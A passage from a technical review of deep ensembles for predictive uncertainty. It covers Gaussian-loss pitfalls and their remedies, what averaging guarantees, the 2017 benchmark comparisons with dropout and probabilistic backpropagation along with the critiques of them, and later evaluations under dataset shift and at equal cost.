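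Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance so that intervals are easy to compute. The Gaussian approximates the mixture well when the members nearly agree. But in the second ensemble, where two of the five members predict 3, the mixture has a density of 0.32 at 3, while the single Gaussian peaks at 1 and has a density of only 0.12 at 3.

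### Learned variance against disagreement alone

Before 2017, researchers commonly trained several networks on squared error and used the spread of their predictions as the variance. This amounts to dropping the first term of the formula above. For the first ensemble in the table, the variance would fall from 0.27 to 0.02.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the shortcut on standard regression datasets. The next table gives each version's NLL and root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the accuracy of the predicted mean. Lower is better for both.

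| Dataset | NLL, spread of 5 networks | NLL, spread of 10 networks | NLL, 1 network with learned variance | NLL, 5 networks with learned variance | RMSE, 5 networks trained on squared error | RMSE, 5 networks with learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 3.09 | 3.28 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 6.03 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.61 | 2.09 |
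| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the first four datasets, one network with a learned variance did far better than the spread of even ten networks. Most of the improvement came from the loss, and using five networks instead of one added less. On the naval propulsion data, however, the spread worked just as well. A simulator produced those data, so there was probably little noise for a learned variance to capture.

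Intervals based on the spread of the members' predictions can be much too narrow. On the Year Prediction data, where the task is to date a song from its sound, 80% intervals computed this way contained only about 20% of the outcomes. If the errors were Gaussian, the standard deviation was about a fifth of what it should have been. Intervals based on the learned variance were well calibrated.

These results show that disagreement alone is a poor estimate of how far off a prediction will be. It may still be a good measure of epistemic uncertainty, which excludes noise in the outcomes.

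The last two columns show that networks which learned a variance predicted the mean less accurately on the first four datasets, most clearly on Energy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed their method's slightly worse RMSE on some datasets to training on NLL instead of squared error.

### Faults of the Gaussian loss and their remedies

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced the loss of accuracy to the gradient for the mean:

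$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu(x) - y}{\sigma^2(x)}$$

Dividing by the variance gives examples with a large predicted variance little influence on training. Early in training, the network fits some regions better than others, and its predicted variance adjusts to match. If the variance at each point equals the squared error, the gradient becomes 1/(μ − y), so an error of 0.01 gives a gradient of 100, while an error of 0.4 gives only 2.5. The network therefore keeps improving its fit where errors are already small and models the larger errors as noise.

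Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this with a sine curve and tiny constant noise. After ten million updates, the network still missed part of the curve and predicted a large variance there. Training on squared error reached the best fit in about 100,000 updates. On a simulated task of predicting how an object slides when pushed, the loss gave little weight to the most important examples, those in which physical interactions took place.

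Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^{2β}, and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}(x)}$$

With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would on squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. In their tests, this value cut the RMSE from 2.25 to 1.12 on Energy and from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the sliding object. It was less successful at producing good distributions. β-NLL with β = 0.5 had the best NLL, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, on five of 12 regression datasets. A loss based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, did so on ten.

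A second fault appears when the network is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the training errors reach zero, only the term ½ log σ² remains, and it falls without limit as the variance shrinks. Training therefore drives the variance towards zero, even when the outcomes are noisy. On new data the errors are no longer zero, and the NLL becomes extremely poor.

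Ensembling does not fix this, because if every member's variance collapses, the mixture variance measures only disagreement between members, which is the shortcut that failed in 2017. The networks in the 2017 benchmarks had a single hidden layer of 50 or 100 units and were trained for 40 passes through the data, so they were less prone to the problem than large modern networks are.

Jordahn and colleagues found that the collapsed variances often ranked the inputs correctly, so multiplying them all by one constant, chosen on held-out data, restored a sensible scale. They also proposed training the network for the mean alone, freezing it, and then fitting the variance on held-out examples. Nix and Weigend had included a similar stage in 1994. The new version fits the variance with linear functions of the network's intermediate layers and averages the resulting distributions. On one molecular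 property, its NLL was −3.46, lower than the −2.93 for the ordinary Gaussian loss and −2.86 for β-NLL, even after both were rescaled. On California house prices, β-NLL did better, with 0.434 against 0.519.

Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see the poorly fitted means that Seitzer and colleagues described. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the NLL on held-out data was best, before the mean had converged. Early stopping cannot explain the poor fit to the sine curve, where training ran a hundred times longer than was needed with squared error. Network size may partly explain the difference, since Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to fit the curve better.

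Two other remedies change how the network learns the variance. The "faithful" method stops the variance part of the loss from altering the layers that the mean and variance share, so the mean trains as it would on squared error. But those layers may then discard information that matters only for the variance. In the natural parametrisation, the network outputs the mean divided by the variance and the negative inverse of the variance, which makes the gradients for the two outputs less dependent on each other. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that this parametrisation can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise. *CAAL* (2026) compares these two methods and β-NLL inside an ensemble with the same architecture and settings, so a user can replace the loss and keep the rest of the procedure.

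### What averaging guarantees

The average prediction can never have a worse NLL than the members have on average. Let pₘ be the probability that member m gives to the class that occurred, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. The inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, applied to t = pₘ/p̄, gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln\frac{p_m}{\bar p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(\frac{p_m}{\bar p} - 1\right) = 0$$

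Rearranging,

$$-\ln \bar p \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(-\ln p_m\right)$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The Brier score is convex too, and for it the improvement has an exact formula. Let pₘₖ be the probability that member m gives to class k, p̄ₖ the average over members, and δₖ equal to 1 for the class that occurred and 0 otherwise. For each class,

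$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{mk}-\delta_k)^2 = (\bar p_k - \delta_k)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{mk}-\bar p_k)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their average add up to zero. Summing over the classes gives

$$\text{Brier(ensemble)} = \text{average Brier(members)} - \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{mk})$$

The gain from averaging therefore equals the variance of the members' probabilities. The main text of the 2022 paper by Abe and colleagues has the sign of this identity reversed, which would make the ensemble worse than its members, but the derivation in the appendix ends with the correct sign.

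If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble gives the true class 0.7 and scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 equals the variance of the members' probabilities, 0.04 for each class, summed over the two classes. If the other class had occurred, the average score would have been 1.06 and the ensemble's 0.98, so the gain would again be 0.08. The gain in negative log-likelihood, however, depends on the outcome. It is 0.04 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

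Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the same relation for regression. They showed that the squared error of an ensemble's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which they called ambiguity. The disagreement doesn't depend on the true answer, so it can be calculated for unlabeled inputs.

The relation also helps explain the trouble with bagging. More disagreement lowers the ensemble's error only if it outweighs any rise in the members' average error. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to fit a square wave, withholding a different 40 of the 200 examples from each to make them disagree more. The ensemble's error was the same as when every network was trained on all 200. In other set-ups, they found that withholding data could help or hurt.

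The ensemble is guaranteed to score at least as well as its members do on average, but the best member can still beat it. In the two-member example, the better member's Brier score of 0.02 beats the ensemble's 0.18. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. If three members in a two-class problem give the true class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the average is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong.

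It also doesn't cover the single Gaussian that replaces the mixture in regression. Suppose two members both predict a mean of 0, with variances of 0.01 and 1, and the outcome is 0. Their average NLL is −0.23. The mixture has a lower NLL of −0.79, but the single Gaussian, whose variance is 0.505, has a higher one of 0.58.

Krogh and Vedelsby also concluded that the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their disagreement, because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. The average error on an input is therefore large whenever the members disagree strongly, but it can also be large when they agree, because they may all have learned the same mistake.

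## The 2017 experiments against Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation

Averaging ensures that an ensemble scores at least as well as its members do on average, but other methods may still beat it. In their abstract, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues claimed that their method's uncertainty estimates were "as good or better than" those of approximate Bayesian networks. They tested this claim by comparing ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP). They left out variational inference because both of these methods had already beaten it on the regression data.

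### Regression on ten datasets

The regression test follows a protocol that Hernández-Lobato and Adams set up for PBP and that Gal and Ghahramani reused for dropout. It covers ten public datasets, often called the UCI datasets because the University of California, Irvine, hosts them. The smallest, Yacht, has 308 examples and the largest, Year Prediction, has 515,345. For most datasets, researchers draw 20 random splits, train on 90% of the examples, test on the other 10%, and average the results. They use five splits for the protein data and one for Year Prediction. All the methods use networks with one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. The ensemble has five members, each trained for 40 passes through the training data.

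Lower is better for both measures in the table.

| Dataset | NLL, PBP | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.41 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 3.28 |
| Concrete | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.67 | 5.23 | 6.03 |
| Energy | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Kin8nm | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
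| Naval propulsion | −3.73 | −3.80 | −5.63 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Power plant | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 4.12 | 4.02 | 4.11 |
| Protein | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Yacht | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Year Prediction | 3.60 | 3.59 | 3.35 | 8.88 | 8.85 | 8.89 |

The ensemble had a lower average NLL than PBP on all ten datasets, and a lower one than dropout on all except Concrete and Wine. But its RMSE was higher than dropout's on every dataset except Kin8nm and naval propulsion.

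Many of these gaps are small compared with the error bars. On Boston housing, the NLL was 2.41 ± 0.25 for the ensemble and 2.46 ± 0.25 for dropout. The table also seems to mix two kinds of error bar. In October 2016 Gal and Ghahramani corrected their standard errors, which they had printed 4.5 times too large (0.85 instead of 0.19 for the RMSE on Boston housing), but the 2017 table still has the old figures. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the old figures match the standard deviation across 20 splits, not the standard error of the average. The ensemble's error bars are of similar size, so they are probably standard deviations too, but those for PBP are standard errors.

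If so, dividing by 4.5 makes some of the differences much clearer. The ensemble's NLL advantage of 0.61 on Energy is more than ten times its standard error of about 0.05, while its advantage of 0.05 on Boston housing is still too small to distinguish from noise. Some of the cases where the ensemble did worse also become clear. Its RMSE on Concrete was 0.80 higher than dropout's, and the standard errors are only about 0.13 and 0.12. These standard errors are themselves rough, because the 20 random test sets share examples.

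### Why a method can win on NLL and lose on RMSE

RMSE depends only on the predicted mean, but NLL also depends on the predicted variance. Suppose the outcomes have a noise variance of 0.25 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half. Model A predicts every mean exactly but has to use one variance for all inputs, and the best choice is the average, 2.125. Model B's means are off by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to its expected squared error, but it learns a separate variance for each half, 0.5 and 4.25.

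| Model | RMSE | Expected NLL, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| A: exact means, one variance | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| B: worse means, two variances | 1.54 | 0.69 |

Probabilistic backpropagation and Monte Carlo dropout each assumed a single noise level for a whole dataset, so their predicted variance could change between inputs only through uncertainty about the weights. The ensemble's members learned a variance for each input. A model that does this can have a worse root-mean-square error (RMSE) than one that assumes a single noise level, yet a better negative log-likelihood (NLL).

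This difference explains much of the ensemble's advantage. A single network with a learned variance had a lower NLL than dropout on Energy (1.61 against 1.99), Kin8nm (−1.11 against −0.95), naval propulsion (−5.65 against −3.80) and protein (2.87 against 2.89). On Boston housing, Concrete and the power plant data, a single network did worse than dropout, and an ensemble of five matched it or came close. The regression table therefore compares two treatments of noise as well as ensembles with dropout. Dropout networks can also learn a variance, as Kendall and Gal showed in 2017.

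Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian loss caused the higher RMSE. In the first version of their paper, they illustrated the effect with a cubic curve that had a small wave added near the origin. Networks trained on squared error followed the wave, while networks that learned a variance treated it as noise. Seitzer and colleagues later found a similar effect on real data. Training on squared error gave an RMSE of 0.92 on the Energy dataset and 4.96 on Concrete, compared with 2.25 and 6.08 for the Gaussian loss. Squared error was best, or statistically tied for best, on all 12 of their datasets.

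Too little training may also have contributed. In 2015 Hernández-Lobato and Adams reported an RMSE of 1.10 on Energy for a single ordinary network, compared with 1.61 for five networks trained on squared error in 2017. They tuned the network's settings and updated its weights after every example, making about 27,600 updates in 40 passes. With the 2017 paper's default batches of 100 examples, 40 passes give only about 280 updates. The Gaussian loss also cannot explain the result on Yacht, the smallest dataset, where the 2017 networks trained on squared error had a higher RMSE (2.78) than those that learned a variance (1.58).

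The ensemble's own figures also changed between versions of the paper. Its RMSE on the Energy dataset fell from 2.86 in the first version to 2.09 in the published one, while its NLL fell only from 1.40 to 1.38.

### Classification as the ensemble grows

For the MNIST digits, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 200 units. Their dropout version switched off 10% of the units after each layer, which worked better than 50%. They compared an ensemble of M networks with the average of M random runs of the dropout network. The ensemble's error rate, NLL and Brier score all improved as M grew, and all were better than dropout's. A smaller network and a convolutional network, a design suited to images, gave similar results. Ensembles also beat dropout on the SVHN house numbers.

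For the same M, an ensemble takes more computation than dropout. In the conference's published reviews of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, one reviewer called the comparison unfair because each extra dropout sample requires only one more run of a trained network, while each extra ensemble member has to be trained from scratch. The same reviewer noted that, in the paper's figures, the ensemble still outperformed dropout when it had fewer members than dropout had samples.

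The ImageNet experiment included no rival method, so it shows only how an ensemble improves with size. The error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Five networks also achieved about 88% of the reduction in negative log-likelihood that ten did.

The Brier score shows why the gains shrink. Given the training data, the members are independent random draws. Let V be the variance of one member's probabilities, summed over the classes and averaged over the test inputs. The average of M members then has a variance of V/M, and the expected score is

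$$\text{Brier}(M) = \text{Brier}(\infty) + \frac{V}{M}$$

Going from one member to M therefore improves the score by V(1 − 1/M), which is 0.8V for five members and 0.9V for ten. Five members should give 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the improvement that ten give. NLL has no exact formula like this, but the ImageNet figures follow nearly the same pattern. If the pattern continued, an unlimited number of members would have an NLL of about 0.77, only slightly below the 0.789 of ten members.

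### Inputs from unknown classes

The next tests used inputs from classes absent from the networks' training data. Networks trained on MNIST digits received letters from NotMNIST, a set of images of the same size. Networks trained on SVHN house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. On ImageNet, networks trained only on pictures of dogs received pictures from the other classes.

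No proper scoring rule can grade these predictions. A scoring rule compares a prediction with the class that occurred, but if the picture shows the letter B, none of the ten digits is correct, and there is no true distribution over the digits for the network to match. Adding "none of these" as an eleventh outcome would not help, because every network gives that outcome a probability of zero and would therefore have an infinite NLL.

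Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead decided in advance what a good prediction should look like. On known classes the probability should concentrate on the correct answer, and on unknown classes it should be closer to uniform. They measured this with entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, about 2.30, when all ten are equally likely.

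Both methods had low entropy on the digits. On the letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with M than dropout's did. Dropout still produced a cluster of predictions with entropy near zero, so it classified some letters as digits with almost full confidence. Adversarial training raised the ensemble's entropy on letters further.

The entropy of the averaged prediction is never lower than the average entropy of the members. Suppose one member gives a probability of 0.99 to "3" and 0.01 to "8", and another does the reverse. Each has an entropy of 0.056, but their average has an entropy of 0.693. If both had given 0.99 to "3", the average would still have an entropy of 0.056. The rise in entropy with M therefore comes from disagreement between members. The relevant evidence is that entropy rose on the letters but stayed low on the digits.

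The ensemble failed to flag some letters as unfamiliar. Its members agreed most on the letter I and some versions of J, which look like the digit 1.

High entropy alone is a poor target, because a network that always gave every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy on letters and be useless on digits. Ovadia and colleagues point out that entropy is not a proper scoring rule. When they showed SVHN images to networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods, even though it applies the same temperature to every input and so cannot detect unfamiliar ones.

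They also repeated the test with MNIST and NotMNIST, using a different network, tuned settings for every method, ten ensemble members and 300 samples for dropout. Most methods made confident but wrong predictions on the NotMNIST letters. Variational inference, which the 2017 paper had left out, did best. The ranking on MNIST did not carry over to their other datasets, so doing best on this pair is weak evidence that a method is better in general.

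Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, note that entropy also mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A badly written digit halfway between 4 and 9 should have high entropy even though it belongs to a known class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that methods of this kind wrongly equate high uncertainty with being out-of-distribution. They add that representing epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem, because the methods still measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar.

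### Accuracy against confidence

In a test closer to how someone might use a classifier, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed digits with letters and counted every prediction on a letter as an error. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, they calculated the accuracy of the predictions with a confidence of at least τ. Accuracy should rise with τ, because more confident predictions should be wrong less often. A user who needs a certain accuracy can read the required threshold off the curve. The ensemble's curve was better than dropout's, because dropout made confident predictions on letters.

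The curve has two limitations, which an invented example with 1,000 digits and 1,000 letters can illustrate. At a threshold of 0.9, two models keep the following predictions:

| Model | Digits kept | Digits correct | Letters kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 891 | 100 | 89.1% |
| Second | 800 | 796 | 20 | 97.1% |

The second model is more accurate on the inputs it keeps, but it rejects 200 digits instead of 100. The curve doesn't show this, so Ovadia and colleagues also plot how many predictions each method keeps at each threshold. The result also depends on the mix of inputs. If the test had only 100 letters and each model kept the same share of them as before, the accuracies would be 97.9% and 99.3%, a much smaller gap.

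### Weaknesses of the regression comparison

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took the regression table's figures for dropout and PBP from the papers that introduced those methods. They did not rerun either method, so differences in training could affect the results as much as differences between the methods.

On Boston housing, which has 13 input values, the five-member ensemble had 4,010 parameters (802 per member, each with two outputs) and the dropout network had 751. But dropout got more training. Gal and Ghahramani used 400 training passes for their final networks because dropout takes longer to converge, while the five ensemble members made 200 in total.

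Dropout was still undertrained after 400 passes through the data. In the October 2016 update to their paper, more than a year before the ensemble paper appeared at the conference, Gal and Ghahramani reported that training ten times as long lowered dropout's NLL on Energy from 1.99 to 1.72. They also tested dropout in a network with two hidden layers. On Boston housing this network has 3,301 parameters, fewer than the ensemble, and its NLL was 2.34 against the ensemble's 2.41. Its NLL was also lower than the ensemble's published result on Concrete, power plant, protein and Wine. The 2017 table included none of these results.

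Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that researchers had often trained a new method until it converged and then compared it with dropout results from a fixed, short training run. They trained dropout for 4,000 passes on nine of the ten datasets, leaving out Year Prediction because tuning on it would have taken too long. In one version they kept the earlier way of choosing the settings, and in another they searched over pairs of dropout rate and noise level and picked the best pair on held-out examples. The next table compares their results with the ensemble's 2017 figures.

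| Dataset | NLL, dropout in 2017 table | NLL, dropout after 4,000 passes | NLL, dropout also tuned | NLL, ensemble | RMSE, dropout also tuned | RMSE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.90 | 3.28 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 2.97 | 2.93 | 3.06 | 4.82 | 6.03 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.72 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 0.54 | 2.09 |
| Kin8nm | −0.95 | −0.97 | −1.14 | −1.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
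| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −3.91 | −4.45 | −5.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 4.01 | 4.11 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 4.27 | 4.71 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.58 |

The ensemble has the better NLL on five of these nine datasets and tuned dropout on four, compared with the earlier count of seven to two, and several of the gaps are only 0.01. Tuned dropout has the lower RMSE on eight datasets, and the two methods tie on naval propulsion. On Energy, where the ensemble had one of its clearest wins, dropout is now ahead on both measures.

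This comparison is unfair in the other direction, since each ensemble member trained for only 40 passes. More training might have improved the members' predictions, or it might have caused the collapse of the learned variance that Jordahn and colleagues described. Mukhoti and colleagues did not test ensembles or include them among the four methods they criticised by name. Their results undermine the 2017 ranking on regression but do not establish a new one.

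The conference's reviewers had raised some of these doubts. One asked whether the regression table was a fair comparison, since deep ensembles provide the likelihood directly and dropout has to estimate it by sampling. The same reviewer asked whether the figures in bold reflected a statistical test. Another felt at first that the experiments did not support the proposal well, and wanted adversarial training compared with simpler ways of varying the training images, such as random cropping. This reviewer also asked whether the ensemble would give uncertain predictions for inputs from known classes that it misclassified. After discussion with the other reviewers, this reviewer raised the paper's score to 6 but still considered adversarial training its weakest part.

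The choice of datasets is another weakness. Filos and colleagues describe the UCI datasets as toy problems because most have few examples and few input values. They proposed a medical test in which a network detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the patients with the least certain predictions go to a doctor. Some methods that did well on the UCI datasets did worse than simpler ones on this task.

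## Later comparisons under dataset shift and at equal cost

Except for tests on inputs from unknown classes, the 2017 experiments evaluated every method on data that resembled its training data. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on shifted data, and its results made deep ensembles the standard baseline for later work. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who had led the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

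### The 2019 benchmark

The benchmark compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. It also included two less compute-intensive variants that apply dropout or variational inference only to the network's last layer. Except on ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings using its log-likelihood on clean validation data.

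For the image tests, the networks learned from clean photographs and then classified distorted copies of the test images. Sixteen types of distortion, such as noise and blur, at five levels of intensity made 80 shifted versions of each test set. A distorted image keeps its correct label, so proper scoring rules apply here, as they could not when a digit classifier was shown letters. The table gives each method's median over the 80 versions. Lower is better throughout, and "ECE" is the expected calibration error.

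| Method | Brier, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Brier, ImageNet | NLL, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.425 | 1.120 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.871 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.771 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.416 | 1.086 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 2.858 | 0.071 |
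| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.823 | 0.064 | – | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.431 | 1.158 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 3.504 | 0.106 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 2.446 | 0.032 |

The ensemble had the best median Brier score and NLL on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 its Brier score was 30% lower than a single network's and 14% lower than dropout's. Dropout had a slightly lower median calibration error there, but the ensemble was better calibrated under severe distortion. In the worst quarter of the test sets, calibration error was at least 0.288 for a single network, 0.180 with temperature scaling, 0.174 for dropout and 0.110 for the ensemble. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew.

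Ovadia and colleagues wrote that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. On ImageNet, it did better on calibration error but not on the proper scores, where its medians were worse than even a single network's. The lack of tuning on ImageNet may explain this. Variational inference is missing from the ImageNet columns because the team had difficulty making it work on a dataset that large.

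An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 networks, with and without dropout. Under medium to heavy distortion, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. The control is informative but limited, because doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights of a convolutional layer, and the team did not build a single network that matched the ensemble's performance on clean images.

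### Text, advertising and genomics

The text experiment used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups on 20 topics. The networks trained on ten of the topics and were then tested on messages from the other ten and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble's predictions consistently had higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics than on the familiar ones. The ensemble also had the best trade-off between accuracy and confidence, while the two last-layer methods did worse than a single network.

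In the genomics experiment, the networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and were then also tested on sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble again did best, but even when its confidence was at least 0.9, it was right less than 65% of the time. Every prediction on an unknown class counted as an error.

On MNIST, variational inference was the least accurate method on clean images, but it had by far the best Brier score, ahead of the ensemble, when the digits were heavily rotated or translated.

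The other exception was Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements used to predict whether a user will click. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing each categorical feature with a random value with a fixed probability. The median Brier score was 0.385 for one network, 0.373 for dropout and 0.366 for the ensemble, but dropout scored better than the ensemble when the replacement probability exceeded 60%. The Brier decomposition partly explains this, because the ensemble lost resolution faster than any other method as the shift grew, although its reliability stayed better than its rivals' over most of the range. Temperature scaling had a median of 0.391, so correcting the probabilities on clean data made them worse on shifted data.

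### What each method costs

"Equal cost" can refer to training, storage or prediction. The next table follows the analysis by Ovadia and colleagues. In it, m is the compute needed to run one whole network or the storage needed to hold it, d is the same quantity for the last layer alone, and k is the number of predictions the method averages.

| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
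| One network, with or without temperature scaling | m | m |
| Dropout, last layer | m + d(k − 1) | m |
| Variational inference, last layer | m + d(k − 1) | m + d |
| Dropout | mk | m |
| Variational inference | mk | 2m |
| Ensemble | mk | mk |

For the same k, an ensemble therefore needs more resources than dropout only for storage and training. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) gives sizes for networks that estimate distance from a photograph. The dropout network took up 56 MB and an ensemble of 18 about 1 GB, and each run took three to four milliseconds with either method. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were better than those of every dropout variant. One variant came close, with dropout after every convolutional layer of the encoder, the part that processes the image.

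In the 2019 image tests, dropout averaged 128 runs per prediction and the ensemble averaged ten. The ensemble won with less than a tenth of dropout's computation at prediction time, but it needed ten times the storage and ten training runs. In the text tests, dropout used five runs per prediction and the ensemble used ten.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, removed this imbalance by comparing ensembles and dropout at the same number of runs, k, for several values of k. They also used a harder shift, training all the networks on computer-generated street scenes and testing them on real ones. The two tasks were filling in a sparse map of distances and labelling every pixel as road, car, pavement and so on.

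To test how well the uncertainties ranked the pixels by error, they discarded the pixels with the highest predicted uncertainty, a few at a time, and compared the remaining error with the error left after discarding the pixels with the largest true errors. To test the size of the uncertainties on the distance task, they built prediction intervals at 100 probability levels and checked how often the intervals at each level contained the true distance.

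The ensemble ranked the errors better than dropout at every number of runs. On the distance task, its intervals became more accurate as k grew, while dropout's became less accurate. On the labelling task, both methods improved with k, but the ensemble improved faster, going from clear overconfidence to slight underconfidence, while dropout stayed somewhat overconfident. Gustafsson and colleagues concede that careful tuning of dropout might close the gap on a given task, since the user must choose where to place it and how many units to switch off. They count the ensemble's lack of such choices among its strengths.

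### How many independent networks is a method worth?

Comparing two methods at equal numbers of runs can still be unfair, because they may differ only in how sharp their probabilities are, which a user can correct afterwards with a single temperature. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that comparing log-likelihoods without this correction can produce almost any ranking. They therefore rescale each method's predictions, including those of ensembles, with that method's best temperature before scoring them. To avoid tuning and testing on the same images, they split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on one half, score the other, and then swap the halves. They average the results over five such splits.

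A difference in log-likelihood of 0.02 may be large on one dataset and trivial on another, so Ashukha and colleagues converted the scores into a common unit, the number of independently trained networks. Let CLL be the log-likelihood at the best temperature, for which higher is better. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method that averages k predictions is

$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k) \,\}$$

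with straight-line interpolation between whole numbers of networks. Suppose ensembles of one, two and three networks score −0.80, −0.74 and −0.72, and dropout reaches −0.76 after 50 runs. That is two-thirds of the way from one network to two, so 50 runs of dropout are worth 1.67 networks.

Across four network designs on the CIFAR datasets and one on ImageNet, the methods fell into three groups. Dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network, performed worst. Methods that collect many sets of weights near a single minimum did better. Methods that visit several minima during one long training run did best among the rivals. One example is the snapshot ensemble, which repeatedly raises and lowers the training step size and saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Many popular methods needed dozens of predictions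 to match a handful of independent networks.

The number of independent networks needed to match an ensemble depends on how well those networks are trained. For one network design on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots performed as well as 100 independent networks, which Ashukha and colleagues took as a sign that the independent networks had not been trained for long enough.

Test-time augmentation, which averages a network's predictions over randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image, was also competitive and required training only one network. On ImageNet, it came close to a plain ensemble with the same number of runs. Giving each ensemble member a different random crop improved the ensemble without extra computation. The random crops raised the ensemble's accuracy but worsened its log-likelihood before rescaling, so the improvement in log-likelihood appeared only after rescaling.

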